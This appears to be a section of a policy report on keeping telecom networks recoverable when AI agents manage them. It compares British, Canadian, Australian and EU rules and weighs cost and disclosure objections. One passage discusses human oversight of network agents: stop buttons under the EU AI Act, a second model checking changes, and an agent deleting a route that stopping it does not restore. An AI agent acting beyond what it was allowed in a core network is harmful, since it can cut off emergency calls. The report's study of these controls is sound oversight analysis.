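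In Britain, the Communications Act requires telecom providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures against anything that compromises their networks, including loss of service. Regulations from 2022 also require them to keep a copy of the information needed for normal operation, and an offline copy where that is proportionate. In its *Network and Service Resilience Guidance* (2024), the regulator Ofcom expects providers to avoid single points of failure, build in automatic failover at key sites, and have suitable processes, tools and training. The guidance also covers keeping management access when the main network fails. Providers may meet their legal duty in another way, but Ofcom can take the guidance into account when it investigates an outage.

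Canada's first measures after the Rogers outage dealt with the consequences of outages. The large operators signed an agreement in September 2022 to help each other in emergencies, including by carrying each other's customers, and to keep the public informed. In 2023 the regulator ordered operators to report major outages within two hours and file a full account within 14 days. Operators were not required to follow Xona's advice to build separate management networks.

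Australia has concentrated on emergency calls. Since November 2025, operators have had to share outage information with the emergency services in real time and ensure that emergency calls can move to another network. Parliament also gave legal powers to a new Triple Zero custodian, which oversees the emergency call system. These rules protect callers while engineers are locked out of a network, but they do not restore the engineers' access. The Bean review's recommendation on remote access to management tools would do that, and the government has accepted it.

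### Human control in the rules on AI

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, so this voluntary guidance applies to most telecom routers only by analogy. It is the only document discussed here that deals directly with lost skill, and it warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual abilities they need when the AI fails. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions, build systems that can fail without stopping essential work, and include AI failures in their emergency plans.

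The EU AI Act is binding but requires less. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand each system's limits, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that halts it in a safe state. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system.

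An operator could satisfy Article 14 with a working stop button and still be unable to restore its network. The article requires a safe state for the AI system, but stopping an agent does not restore a route it has deleted. The required training covers overseeing the AI, which an engineer can do well without having configured a router by hand in years. Another article of the Act mentions backup or fail-safe plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

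It is also uncertain how many network agents the duty will cover. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes telecom networks, cloud services and DNS. Its introductory text describes such components as protecting physical integrity or people's health and safety, without being necessary for the system to function. A data centre's fire alarm controller fits that description, but an agent that routes traffic does not fit it well, because a network needs routing to function. However, the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, and a routing failure can do so by blocking emergency calls. An operator that gives an agent control of its core network would therefore be unwise to rely on the narrower description in the introductory text.

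### Objections on cost and disclosure

Operators' cost objection is strongest against measures that apply to every site. Ofcom estimated in 2023 that an hour of backup power at every British mobile mast would cost between about £0.9 billion and £1.8 billion, and left that measure out of its guidance while it gathered more evidence. Access for engineers is much cheaper because it is needed mainly at core and control sites. If an operator had 2,000 such sites and spent £500 a year at each on a modem and another company's mobile connection, it would pay £1 million a year. Testing the connections would add staff time, but the total would still be small for a national operator.

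Simulating each change and having a second model check it both add to computing costs, and NGMN says operators lack guidance on balancing safety and performance against the cost of running agents. These costs are a fair reason to check routine antenna adjustments less thoroughly than changes to the core, but not to skip an annual restoration test, which costs the same however many decisions the agent makes.

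Operators argue that disclosing a detailed account of an outage can help attackers and competitors. Rogers blacked out large parts of its 2022 submission to the regulator on such grounds. The argument has some merit, because an attacker who reads that a control centre has only one way in learns what to cut. It is weaker once the operator has fixed the fault. Secrecy also harms other operators, who can't check for a weakness they have never heard of. NGMN encourages its members to share lessons, but only "non-sensitive" ones, and the most useful lessons about lost access are likely to be sensitive.

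A regulator could ask for the full account of an outage in confidence and immediately publish a few facts that reveal no addresses or passwords: how long staff were without access, how long diagnosis took, whether the first rollback worked, and whether an AI agent had made or approved any of the changes. It could publish the technical details when the repair is complete, as happened in Canada, where Xona's review appeared two years after the outage.
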